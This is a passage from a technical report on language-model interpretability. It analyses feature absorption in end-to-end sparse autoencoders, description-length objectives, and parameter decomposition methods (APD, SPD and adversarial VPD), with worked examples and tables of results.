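Karvonen suggests the lower scores may come from training on unshuffled activations, because neighbouring tokens in a passage tend to be about the same things. He proposes much larger batches as a possible remedy.

But none of the methods in this comparison used shuffling, and each batch was a single passage of 1,024 tokens. The SAEs trained on squared error had equally correlated batches, so the lack of shuffling alone can't explain a difference between them and the end-to-end SAEs. It could still matter if correlated tokens harm training on KL divergence more than training on squared error.

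Another experiment gives some evidence against that. Karvonen fine-tuned TopK SAEs with batches of 2 passages (about 2,000 tokens) and 32 passages (about 33,000 tokens), and found only minor differences between them on SAEBench. But these SAEs had already learned their latents from shuffled activations. Correlated batches might do more harm in end-to-end training from scratch over 500 million tokens, where Karvonen found the large gap.

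The learning rate is another possible cause, since he didn't retune it for end-to-end training. A poorly chosen rate could produce more mixed latents without noticeably raising cross-entropy, because many different dictionaries preserve the output about equally well.

Alternatively, the combined loss may really encourage absorption of first letters. In ordinary text, a word's first letter probably has little effect on the next word, so the KL term does little to reward using one of the SAE's $K$ active latents for "starts with S". The squared-error term still rewards reconstructing the letter's direction, and the SAE can do this without activating another latent if the decoder column for "short" includes that direction. An end-to-end SAE might then absorb more first letters than a local one, but absorb no more, or even less, when the parent feature often affects the output.

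Fourth, the SAEBench score may have risen without the usual kind of absorption. The score measures how much of the letter's direction comes from other latents instead of the main ones, counting only a limited number of those with the largest projections onto that direction. In the earlier shrinkage example, contributions of 0.9 from the main latent and 0.2 from unrelated ones gave a score of 0.18. If an SAE represents the letter less strongly, so that the main latent contributes only 0.3 and the others are unchanged, the score rises to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, even though no child has taken over any more of the letter's direction.

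The ablation step from the original absorption test would help distinguish these last two explanations, because it checks whether the model uses another latent's contribution to spell the word.

### Entangled but faithful features

Karvonen also suggests that the benchmark may be at fault. SAEBench gives higher scores to latents that separate concepts as people would, but the model's own features may be more entangled. End-to-end SAEs could then describe the model's computation more faithfully and still score lower.

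This is a fair point about tests such as RAVEL, where it isn't obvious that the model stores a city's location and language separately. It is less convincing for absorption, at least in the case of "short". The "short" latent affected spelling almost entirely through its "starts with S" component, so the model was evidently using that component separately from the rest of the latent. An SAE that merges the two describes that computation less accurately, even if it preserves the prediction perfectly. On ordinary text, where spelling matters less, the model might not use the distinction in the same way.

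Later papers do little to help decide between these explanations. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the model's output to select training data. For each token, they estimate which layer's activation most affects the prediction, then train one TopK SAE on the selected activations with squared error. With 64 active latents, substituting the reconstruction lowered the model's cross-entropy by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. They attribute the decrease to the SAE removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. However, they use the actual next token to choose the layer, which makes an improvement in predicting that token harder to interpret.

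Zeng and colleagues also report less redundancy in the dictionary. Like the cosine results of Braun and colleagues, this supports the first step of the reply, that an output objective discourages needless latents, but doesn't establish the second, that the general latents then fire on more of the cases they should.

A replication of Karvonen's absorption result would need to compare end-to-end and local SAEs over several training runs. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* already includes end-to-end and TopK SAEs among its baselines, trained on eight language models with five random seeds each. It evaluates correspondence between layers, steering, preservation of the output and the effects of removing latents. Testing SAEs like these for absorption would show whether Karvonen's result holds across models and seeds. To test the reply as well, researchers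 would need parent features whose children differ in how much they affect the output, and would have to measure the parent latent's recall on each child separately.

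## Counting description length instead of active features

Output KL divergence changes how the loss measures accuracy, while another proposal changes the sparsity term. This proposal replaces the count of active latents with the number of bits needed to state which latents are active and how strongly. It rests on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best of several explanations that fit the data equally well is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down.

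Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this principle to SAEs. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend, accurate to within an agreed tolerance. The message contains the decoder, sent once, and the latents' values for each token. With enough text, the decoder adds little to the message's total length. For an SAE with 25,000 latents on GPT-2's 768-number activations, a decoder stored at 7 bits per number adds about 1.3 bits per token over 100 million tokens, while the latents take more than a thousand bits per token.

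### What L0 leaves out

L0 counts every active latent equally, but the number of bits needed to describe one depends on the size of the dictionary and the precision required. Identifying one latent out of 25,000 takes $\log_2 25{,}000$, or 14.6 bits, and one out of 16 million takes about 24. Stating the latent's strength takes another 7 bits if the receiver has to distinguish 128 levels, but only 3 if eight levels are enough.

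How often a latent fires matters too. An efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an event of probability $p$, so common events get short messages. A latent that fires on a tenth of tokens, like "elephant" in the running example, costs 3.32 bits when it fires and 0.15 when it doesn't. The average is 0.469 bits per token, which is the latent's entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A latent that fires on half of all tokens, like "animal", takes 1 bit to encode. It adds five times as much to L0 as the "elephant" latent but only about twice as much to the description length.

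For a quick estimate, Ayonrinde and colleagues use an upper bound that includes dictionary size and precision but ignores frequency:

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $D$ is the number of latents and $B$ is the number of bits for each strength. They apply it to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and $B = 7$, and get 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

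Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the sparsest possible dictionary, which has a separate latent for every possible 128-token text, so that L0 is 1. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but this seems to be a mistake. Naming one of $50{,}257^{128}$ latents takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 to this, giving 2,006, whereas the published figure is 1,999 multiplied by 7. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. They point out that the comparison also favours the SAE because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations.

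### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose between trained SAEs, not to train them. The researcher sets an error tolerance, trains SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet it, and rounds the latents' strengths as coarsely as it allows. The description length is the sum of the entropies of the rounded latents, and the researcher picks the SAE with the smallest sum. The tolerance can apply to squared error or to the increase in the language model's cross-entropy, so the method can be combined with an output objective.

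Adding the entropies latent by latent is meant to let a person understand each latent without knowing which others are active. Compression alone wouldn't guarantee this, since the shortest code for the activations might be unreadable.

They tested the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using batch TopK SAEs that all reached a squared error of about 0.015. Each strength took roughly 5 bits. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long descriptions because they had many strengths to state, and their latents looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide, sparse SAEs also had long descriptions because naming each active latent took more bits, and their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimizing L0 would instead have favoured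 the SAEs that memorized whole digits.

This result is encouraging for choosing the width, but it comes from one experiment on small images, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents by eye. Training and comparing many SAEs would also take a lot of compute for a large language model. For future work, they suggest including the entropy directly in the loss.

### When splitting saves bits

To examine feature splitting, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two SAEs on a pair of features, A and B, each either present or absent. The first SAE has a latent for each feature. The second has three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second always has a lower L0 because it uses one latent when both features are present, while the first uses two.

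The three-latent SAE doesn't always need fewer bits, though. Suppose A and B each occur on 20 per cent of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on 4 per cent, and the two-latent SAE takes 1.444 bits per token while the three-latent SAE takes 1.511. If they occur together on 15 per cent, the two-latent SAE still takes 1.444 bits, but the three-latent SAE takes 1.183. Minimising description length therefore discourages a separate latent for features that occur together mostly by chance, but allows one for features that usually occur together.

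This rule is less helpful for absorption. If B is a child of A, it never occurs without A, so the "B only" latent never fires. The remaining latents, "A without B" and "both", are the ones full absorption produces. A parent and child are also strongly correlated by definition, and the rule tends to favour splitting strongly correlated features.

### The animal-elephant example in bits

The calculations in this part are this report's own. They assume each feature has a fixed strength, so only the token's case has to be transmitted: no animal, an elephant, or another animal.

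Without absorption, the "animal" latent fires on half of tokens and the "elephant" latent on a tenth. Coding them separately takes $H(0.5) + H(0.1) = 1.469$ bits. With full absorption, the "animal" latent fires on only 40 per cent of tokens, and coding takes $H(0.4) + H(0.1) = 1.440$ bits. Absorption still reduces the number of bits, but only by 2 per cent, whereas it reduces L0 by a sixth.

A better code would use the fact that every elephant is an animal. It encodes whether the "animal" latent is on, which takes 1 bit, and encodes the "elephant" latent only when "animal" is on. The "animal" latent is on for half of tokens, and a fifth of those are elephants, so the average length is $1 + 0.5 \times H(0.2) = 1.361$ bits per token. This is the entropy of the three cases, so no code can do better on average.

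The absorbed latents can have the same description length. They never fire together, so the code can record whether the "animal" latent is on, and record the "elephant" latent only when the "animal" latent is off. This takes $H(0.4) + 0.6 \times H(1/6)$, which is again 1.361 bits.

| What the objective counts | No absorption | Half absorption ($\delta = 0.5$) | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
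| Active latents (L0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Bits, each latent coded separately | 1.469 | 1.830 | 1.440 |
| Bits, with a code that uses how the latents are related | 1.361 | 1.361 | 1.361 |

A code that accounts for the hierarchy thus removes the reward for absorption but doesn't penalize it, because the latents distinguish the same three cases at any level of absorption, and the best code depends only on how likely those cases are. Something else in the objective would have to favour solutions in which the "animal" latent fires on elephants.

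The middle column shows an unexpected advantage of separate coding. At half absorption, the "animal" latent has three possible strengths, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the code has to specify which one occurs. Training that started without absorption and changed $\delta$ gradually would therefore have to pass through longer descriptions before reaching the slightly shorter one at full absorption. This barrier may be much lower in a language model, because a feature's strength already varies from token to token.

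The 2 per cent saving is unusually small, however, because "animal" is on for half of all tokens. If a parent occurs on 1 per cent of tokens and a child on a fifth of those, coding the latents separately takes 0.102 bits without absorption and 0.088 with it, a saving of 13 per cent. Most features that researchers look for are rare, so counting bits latent by latent would reward absorbing them nearly as much as counting active latents does.

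Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss a very similar pair, "animal" and "bird", and conclude that the hierarchical version always has the shorter description. But they compare absorbed latents coded separately with unabsorbed latents coded hierarchically, so both the latents and the code change. In the animal-elephant example, this is the comparison between 1.440 and 1.361, and the whole difference comes from the code. Their proposed tree-shaped SAE would rule out full absorption, but through its rule that a child latent can fire only if its parent does rather than through the bit count.

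### Bits for naming parts of the weights

The same principle can apply to a model's weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which splits the weights into components that sum to the original weights. They assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, and look for the components that give the shortest description of the mechanisms used.

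In the simplest case, every component is a rank-one matrix, meaning the product of one column of numbers and one row. An attribution estimates how much each component affects the output on a given input. With $C$ components and $\alpha$ bits per attribution, listing every attribution costs $C\alpha$ bits. If only $N(x)$ components have any effect on input $x$, it is usually cheaper to list just those, with an index and an attribution for each:

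$$\text{bits}(x) = N(x)\,(\alpha + \log_2 C)$$

With 1,024 components, 7 bits per attribution and 20 active components, the short list costs 340 bits and the full list 7,168.

Some mechanisms may need more than one rank-one matrix. If two such matrices always act together, treating them as one component saves an index, reducing the cost from $2\alpha + 2\log_2 C$ to $2\alpha + \log_2 C$. In general, the cost is

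$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha\,\text{rank}(P_c)\big)$$

where $\text{rank}(P_c)$ is the total rank of component $c$ over all the weight matrices it includes. The first term favours few active components and the second favours simple ones. APD adds a separate term that makes the components sum to the original weights, and trains on smoother substitutes for the number of active components and the rank, since neither has a useful gradient.

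Although $\alpha$ is defined as a number of bits, in practice it sets how finely APD divides the network. At $\alpha = 0$, rank adds nothing to the description length, so the shortest description uses a single component containing the whole network. As $\alpha$ grows, two matrices must act together more consistently for merging them to shorten the description, and in the limit every component has rank one.

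The bit count alone favours absorption in the weights as well. Suppose a network needs one rank-one matrix for every animal and another only for elephants, with the usual probabilities, 1,024 components and $\alpha = 7$. By this report's calculation, keeping the two matrices separate takes 10.2 bits per input on average, and merging them takes 12. An absorbed version, with one component for other animals and a rank-two component that combines both matrices for elephants, takes 9.2. It averages 1 bit less than keeping them separate at any $\alpha$, because it needs one fewer index on every elephant input. Any protection against absorption therefore has to come from the other requirements, such as the one that the components sum to the original weights.

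### The result depends on the code

Description length depends on a choice of what the message contains and what the receiver already knows, even though it sounds more objective than sparsity. For the GPT-2 SAE, the estimate of 1,405 bits assumes that the sender lists the active latents one after another. Their order carries no information, and a code that doesn't encode it needs only about 1,100 bits.

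Papers also differ on what the description length includes. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) counts only the active latents and leaves out the SAE's parameters, treating them as shared infrastructure. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets its loss as three code lengths, for the reconstruction error, the coefficients, and each dictionary direction used at least once in the data. Adding a fixed code length per direction would discourage splitting but not absorption, because the animal-elephant SAE uses two directions with or without absorption.

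*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) applies the term "description length" to the number of active directions itself. It proves that if features combine in sufficiently varied ways, no other dictionary that describes the data exactly can use fewer active directions than those features do. The absorbed version of the animal-elephant SAE does use fewer, so nested features like animal and elephant can't satisfy the theorem's condition.

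Changing the code can also change what counts as a feature. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group directions into blocks that switch on together. Identifying which two of eight directions are active takes 4.8 bits, but if the eight are grouped into four blocks of two, identifying the one active block takes 2 bits. Larger blocks leave less error to describe but require more coordinates. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and their descriptions were shorter than those from single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity tested.

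A block containing both $f_1$ and $f_2$ would fire on every animal, elephants included, and its coordinates would indicate which kind. The description again takes 1.361 bits in the running example, and there is no separate "animal" latent that can go missing. But rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change the reconstruction, so the axes are arbitrary and a researcher would still have to find the "elephant" direction. Fel and colleagues tested only vision models, so it isn't clear that blocks would also shorten descriptions of a language model's activations.

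*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a reason to penalize weight subcomponents more heavily when the model uses them often. A rounding error in a subcomponent's weights does damage on every token that needs the subcomponent, so keeping the total damage below a fixed limit takes more precision when more tokens need it. If the damage grows with the square of the error, four times as many tokens require one extra bit per weight.

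Naming a frequent latent takes fewer bits than naming a rare one, but storing a frequent subcomponent takes more. The paper turns the second code length into a penalty that grows roughly as $s\log_2 s$, where $s$ is the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. For the firing counts in the animal-elephant example over 1,000 tokens, full absorption reduces this penalty by 20 per cent, slightly more than it reduces L0.

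The paper groups subcomponents into larger components using a cost of the same form as APD's, but $\alpha$ means something different. One imagined reader studies the whole dataset, already has the dictionary, and needs only the index of each active component. Another studies a single input and also needs those components' weights. $\alpha$ sets how much the second reader's description length counts. The researchers didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the groups because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

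They also raise a more basic objection to their own method. They want a short description of the computation that turns an input into an output, but they minimize the description length of the weights involved, and weights with a short description can still carry out a complicated computation. They regard low rank and the frequency penalty as stand-ins for simplicity and see no reason to think these are the best ones. In their view, how to measure the simplicity of a subcomponent's computation in general is still an open problem.

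## Decomposing parameters instead of activations

To decompose a model's parameters, researchers split its weight matrices into pieces and work out which pieces the model needs on each token. This method replaces the SAE, so it has no encoder, dictionary of activation directions or reconstructed activation vector. The MATS post mentions parameter-space methods alongside output KL divergence, but only output KL divergence can serve as a new loss for an existing SAE.

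### Why look at parameters?

An activation vector results from running the model on text, so it reflects the structure of the text as well as what the model does. In the running example, every elephant token has the activation $f_1 + f_2$ because every elephant is an animal. The activations at this layer would be the same whether later layers treat elephants specially or like any other animal, so a local SAE benefits from an "elephant" latent either way. Parameters, by contrast, define the computation itself. If part of a weight matrix reads the "animal" direction, it does so on both cat and elephant tokens, however often elephants appear.

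*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also argues that a transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces and can represent computations that the original architecture couldn't. But any selection of weight pieces is still a valid set of weights for the original model, so researchers can edit the model by editing a piece, and may find it easier to predict the model's behavior on unfamiliar text. The same method also works on both attention layers and MLPs, which have been hard to treat with one activation-based method.

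Decomposing parameters still depends on data, because a weight matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. For example, the matrix that leaves every two-number vector unchanged can be split into a piece for $f_1$ and a piece for $f_2$, or into pieces for the directions $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that you can't tell from the weights alone which pieces the model uses. The methods below all choose between decompositions by running the model on a sample of text, so a piece that matters only for text outside the sample will look unnecessary.

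### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists four properties that the pieces, or components, should have:

- They sum to the model's weights.
- The model needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Any set of components that includes the needed ones is enough to produce the model's output.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it contains as little computational machinery as possible.

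The list assumes that the network is modular, with different parts doing different things on different inputs. We have reason to expect this, because a piece of a weight matrix contributes nothing when the direction it reads is absent from the activation, and a neuron passes nothing on when its activation function outputs zero. But if a network used all its weights equally on every input, no decomposition could satisfy the second requirement.

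The requirements rule out trivial answers. Without the demand for simplicity, the whole model would count as one component, needed on every input.

Any set of components that includes the needed ones should reproduce the model's output, and this requirement rules out a lookup table. Suppose a researcher creates one component for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text, and marks it as the only one needed there. One more component, never marked as needed, makes up the difference from the real weights. These components sum to the weights, only one is needed at a time, and the output matches the model's on every training text, but they don't explain how the model works. The scheme fails if someone leaves in a few components for other texts, because these change the output.

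This requirement also detects components that cancel each other out. If one raises a word's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as needed.

If a decomposition passes, explanations of single texts should combine into larger ones. If one set of components accounts for the output on one text and another set accounts for the output on a second, the two sets together should account for both outputs.

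### Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition

The previous section described the bit count of Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), a method from January 2025. Each APD component can include values for every weight in the model. APD and its immediate successor recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that didn't line up with single neurons or layers, overlapped in superposition, or took up several dimensions.

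APD is hard to scale because every component takes as much memory as the model. The language model discussed below has about 28 million weights in its decomposed matrices, so splitting them into 38,912 APD components would require storing 1.1 trillion numbers.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed this in June 2025 with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD). Their pieces, called subcomponents, each belong to a single weight matrix and have rank one:

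$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Here $V_c$ is the direction that subcomponent $c$ reads and $U_c$ is the direction it writes. On an input $x$, the subcomponent adds $U_c$ multiplied by the dot product $V_c \cdot x$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.36 million. Subcomponents of the smaller attention matrices take 1,536 numbers each, so all 38,912 subcomponents together take about 121 million.

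A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows mechanisms that work on features in superposition. Because each subcomponent has rank one, a mechanism may involve several of them, often in different matrices, and researchers then have to group them.

SPD also introduced a small network that learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each input. During training, SPD tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces that the network marks as unneeded.

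The first experiments were mostly on toy models. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) then extended SPD to transformers, with a new loss term and a prediction network suited to sequences. They tested it on a toy transformer that had learned induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. In induction, one attention head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses this record to find what followed the current token when it last appeared. The decomposition recovered both steps. In GPT-2 small, they also found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

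The GPT-2 result covers only one layer, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that no application of SPD had measured the output under removals chosen to damage it. Random removals can make a decomposition look better than it is because they measure average damage, while the third requirement applies to every possible removal.

### How adversarial decomposition works

Adversarial Parameter Decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use, adds a search for the most harmful removals. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced it in April 2026 and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The decomposition covers the 24 weight matrices in the model's attention layers and MLPs, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back.

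A separate network estimates a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every token. If $g$ is 0, partly or fully removing the subcomponent at that token should leave the model's output unchanged, while a $g$ of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay.

This network is itself a transformer, and it takes in the activations entering all 24 matrices at once. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. It also processes the whole passage, including later tokens. This suits its task because what the model computes at one token can affect its predictions several tokens on. But a subcomponent's causal importance at a token can therefore depend on text the model hasn't yet processed, as can the firing of a Gradient SAE's latent.

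Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore lies between $g$ and 1. With $g = 0.25$ and $r = 0.4$, for example, it is 0.55. The masked subcomponents add up to a new weight matrix, which can differ from token to token, and the model runs with these matrices in place of its own. The reconstruction loss is the KL divergence between the original output and the masked output.

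If the mask were just $g$, training would test only the removal of all unneeded subcomponents at once. A decomposition could then do well by the lookup-table trick. Varying $r$ also tests cases where unneeded subcomponents are partially removed, or where only some of them are removed.

The remainder is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. It always has a causal importance of 0, so the model should also produce the right output without it.

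### One masked forward pass

Suppose a model reads an elephant token, whose activation is $f_1 + f_2$, and must output "yes" or "no". Its last weight matrix consists of two subcomponents. The "animal" subcomponent reads $f_1$ and adds 2.1 to the score for "yes". The "elephant" subcomponent reads $f_2$ and subtracts 0.1 from the score for "no". The scores are therefore 2.1 and −0.1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10.

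Suppose the importance network gives "animal" a causal importance of 1 and "elephant" 0. The "animal" mask must be 1. If the random number for "elephant" is 0.4, its mask is also 0.4, so "elephant" subtracts only 0.04 from the score for "no". The probability of "yes" falls from 0.900 to 0.895.

| Causal importance ("animal", "elephant") | How $r$ is set | Masks | Scores ("yes", "no") | Probability of "yes" | KL divergence |
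|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 1, 1 | 2.1, −0.1 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | Random, 0.4 | 1, 0.4 | 2.1, −0.04 | 0.895 | 0.0002 |
| 1, 0 | Worst case | 1, 0 | 2.1, 0 | 0.891 | 0.0005 |
| 0, 0 | Random, 0.4 for both | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.84, −0.04 | 0.707 | 0.110 |
| 0, 0 | Worst case | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.369 |

In the last two rows, the network has wrongly marked "animal" as unneeded. The random mask reveals the mistake, but the worst-case mask produces more than three times the loss. The worst case is easy to find with two subcomponents, but with 38,912, random masks will almost never come close to it, so VPD searches for it by gradient ascent.

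### The five loss terms

The full loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it measures | Requirement it serves | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence with random masks | Any set containing the needed pieces suffices | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence with harmful masks | Any set containing the needed pieces suffices | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Total causal importance per token | Few pieces needed | 0.0002 |
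| Frequency minimality | Extra cost for pieces that are often important | Simplicity | 0.0001 |
| Weight difference | Mean squared size of the remainder | Pieces sum to the weights | 10,000,000 |

Stochastic reconstruction uses one random draw per training step. On each step, VPD masks a random selection of the 24 matrices and leaves the others intact, because earlier work on SPD found that mixing single-matrix and whole-model tests works better than using either alone. This term mainly stops training from stalling early.

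For adversarial reconstruction, an optimiser adjusts the values of $r$ to increase the KL divergence, while the rest of training pushes it down. Restarting this search on every batch would take a lot of compute, so VPD carries the values of $r$ over between batches and updates them three times per step. When training omitted the adversarial term, gradient ascent could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random.

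The two minimality terms depend only on the causal importances. Over a batch of $N$ tokens, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c) \qquad s_c = \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,c}^{\,p}$$

The power $p$ starts at 2 and falls steadily to 0.4 during training. At $p = 2$, a causal importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum. At $p = 0.4$ it adds 0.40, so by the end the sum is much closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance. Training starts with the higher power because it is easier to optimise.

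The rank-one constraint doesn't always separate unrelated mechanisms, because two of them can sometimes fit into a single rank-one matrix. Frequency minimality, which the previous section derived from code lengths, helps to separate them. If each mechanism is important on a different 256 tokens, importance minimality is 512 before dividing by $N$, whether they are kept together or apart. Frequency minimality is 4,609 for the combined subcomponent and 4,099 for the two separate ones, so it favours splitting them. Even with this term, some subcomponents still seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation pointed along or against the direction they read.

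The weight-difference term has a very large coefficient because the squared differences are so small. By the end of training, this term contributed 24.0 to a total loss of 24.6. The reconstruction terms contributed about 0.41 and the two minimality terms about 0.22.

### Importance minimality is a sparsity term

Importance minimality is a sparsity penalty applied to causal importance instead of to the strengths of latents. It penalizes every subcomponent that is estimated to be needed on a token. Frequency minimality also encourages sparsity, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* recommends lowering the weight on importance minimality when raising the one on frequency minimality. The weight on importance minimality is also among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active.

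The elephant example shows how this penalty affects which subcomponents are marked as important. VPD trains on batches of 32,768 tokens, of which about 3,277 would concern elephants at the usual rates. Marking the "elephant" subcomponent as fully important on all of them would add 0.0002 + 0.0001 × 11.7, or about 0.0014, to the loss on each elephant token. Marking it as unimportant would add at most 0.0005 in KL divergence, so the loss is lower that way, even though the subcomponent slightly affects the output. Marking the "animal" subcomponent as important adds about 0.0016 per animal token, but marking it as unimportant on an elephant token would add 0.18 through the adversarial term alone.

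Causal importance therefore depends partly on the chosen loss weights. With less pressure for sparsity, the "elephant" subcomponent would count as needed on the same tokens in the same model. The researchers suggest that this might be remedied by a function that predicts the level of detail at which each subcomponent starts to matter, so that one decomposition could give both short and detailed descriptions.

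Unlike an SAE's L1 penalty, importance minimality doesn't directly reward shrinkage. Shrinking a subcomponent's weights doesn't in itself reduce its causal importance, and the weight-difference term penalises any resulting gap between the subcomponents' sum and the original matrix.

### What VPD found in a 67-million-parameter model

The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with about 10,000 alive, meaning that their average causal importance exceeded one in a million. On an average token, 205 subcomponents, or 2.1 per cent of those alive, had a causal importance above zero. That is between eight and nine per weight matrix, and the matrices have ranks of up to 768. The second layer had by far the fewest subcomponents, with 848 alive and 19 above zero on an average token. The last layer had 3,472 alive and 92 above zero.

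Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention matrices, one responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and another to words about position in time. These subcomponents usually spread across several attention heads. One pair, important on nearly every token, directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in every head that had it, so the pair is a better unit of analysis for this behaviour than any single head.

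How well the decomposition reproduces the model's predictions depends on the masks. The original model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 on held-out text. The other figures in this table exclude the remainder.

| Subcomponents kept | Cross-entropy | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between $g$ and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
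| Only those with $g$ above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its $g$ | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The figure of 2.72 shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights, but it does not measure sparsity, because nothing has been removed. The closest equivalent to the usual test of an SAE is to run the model only on the subcomponents marked as important, which gives 2.94, an increase of 0.23.

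Training doesn't directly optimise any of the metrics in the last four rows. Adding them to the loss could easily have produced almost perfect scores, but those scores would have been weak evidence, because a decomposition can do well with one fixed set of masks without capturing the model's mechanisms. The increase of 0.23 is therefore harder to dismiss as a result of optimising for the test than the figures for end-to-end SAEs are.

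The last column gives the share of its training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares these figures with the 10 per cent for GPT-4 with one layer replaced by a large SAE, and notes that VPD replaces a whole model. The comparison is rough, as the paper acknowledges, because it assumes that both models used their training with similar efficiency. The small model trained on about 52 billion tokens, nearly 800 per parameter, and was improving very slowly by the end. An increase of only 0.01 in its loss is therefore equivalent to losing 18 per cent of its training compute.

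### Robustness to harmful masks

The adversarial test measures the third requirement more strictly. It starts with new values of $r$ and adjusts them to do as much damage as possible, while keeping every subcomponent that the importance network marked as fully needed. The damage grows quickly with the number of search steps.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
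|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the masks have made the model much worse than that, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents clearly matter a great deal.

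The decomposition may still be useful despite this, since complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift a word's score by 0.01, half of them up and half down, so that together they cancel out. A search that removes only the ones that lower the score would raise it by 50. The researchers would still want to call these subcomponents unneeded, because hardly anyone studying or editing the model would find that combination by chance.

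For this reason, the test applies the same values of $r$ to all 128 passages in a batch, so that the search can't exploit the noise in any single passage. It is meant to expose systematic faults, such as a removal that damages predictions on many unrelated texts. This makes the high figures more worrying, although a search with tens of thousands of adjustable values may still be able to fit 128 passages. Applying the masks from one batch to new text would be a useful further check.

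*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that its decomposition is less robust than the researchers would like and that they don't know how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they propose that a decomposition should withstand the removals people would realistically make. They also suspect that better search methods in training would make decompositions much more robust.

Another weakness of VPD is that it doesn't find the same set of subcomponents in each training run. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, but only 0.28 for the rank-one matrices that combine the two. For untrained subcomponents, the matrices' average similarity was 0.01, so the runs agree far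 more than they would by chance.

Two runs of KL-only end-to-end SAEs also produced different results, and constraining the weights does not seem to remove this problem. The VPD researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. That is possible, but it weakens the claim that looking at parameters reveals the model's own parts.

Training only on KL can also produce the right predictions from the wrong internal activations. VPD does somewhat better on this weakness. Its loss has no term for hidden activations, yet its squared error on them was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when the researchers added such a term.

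### Attempts to scale up

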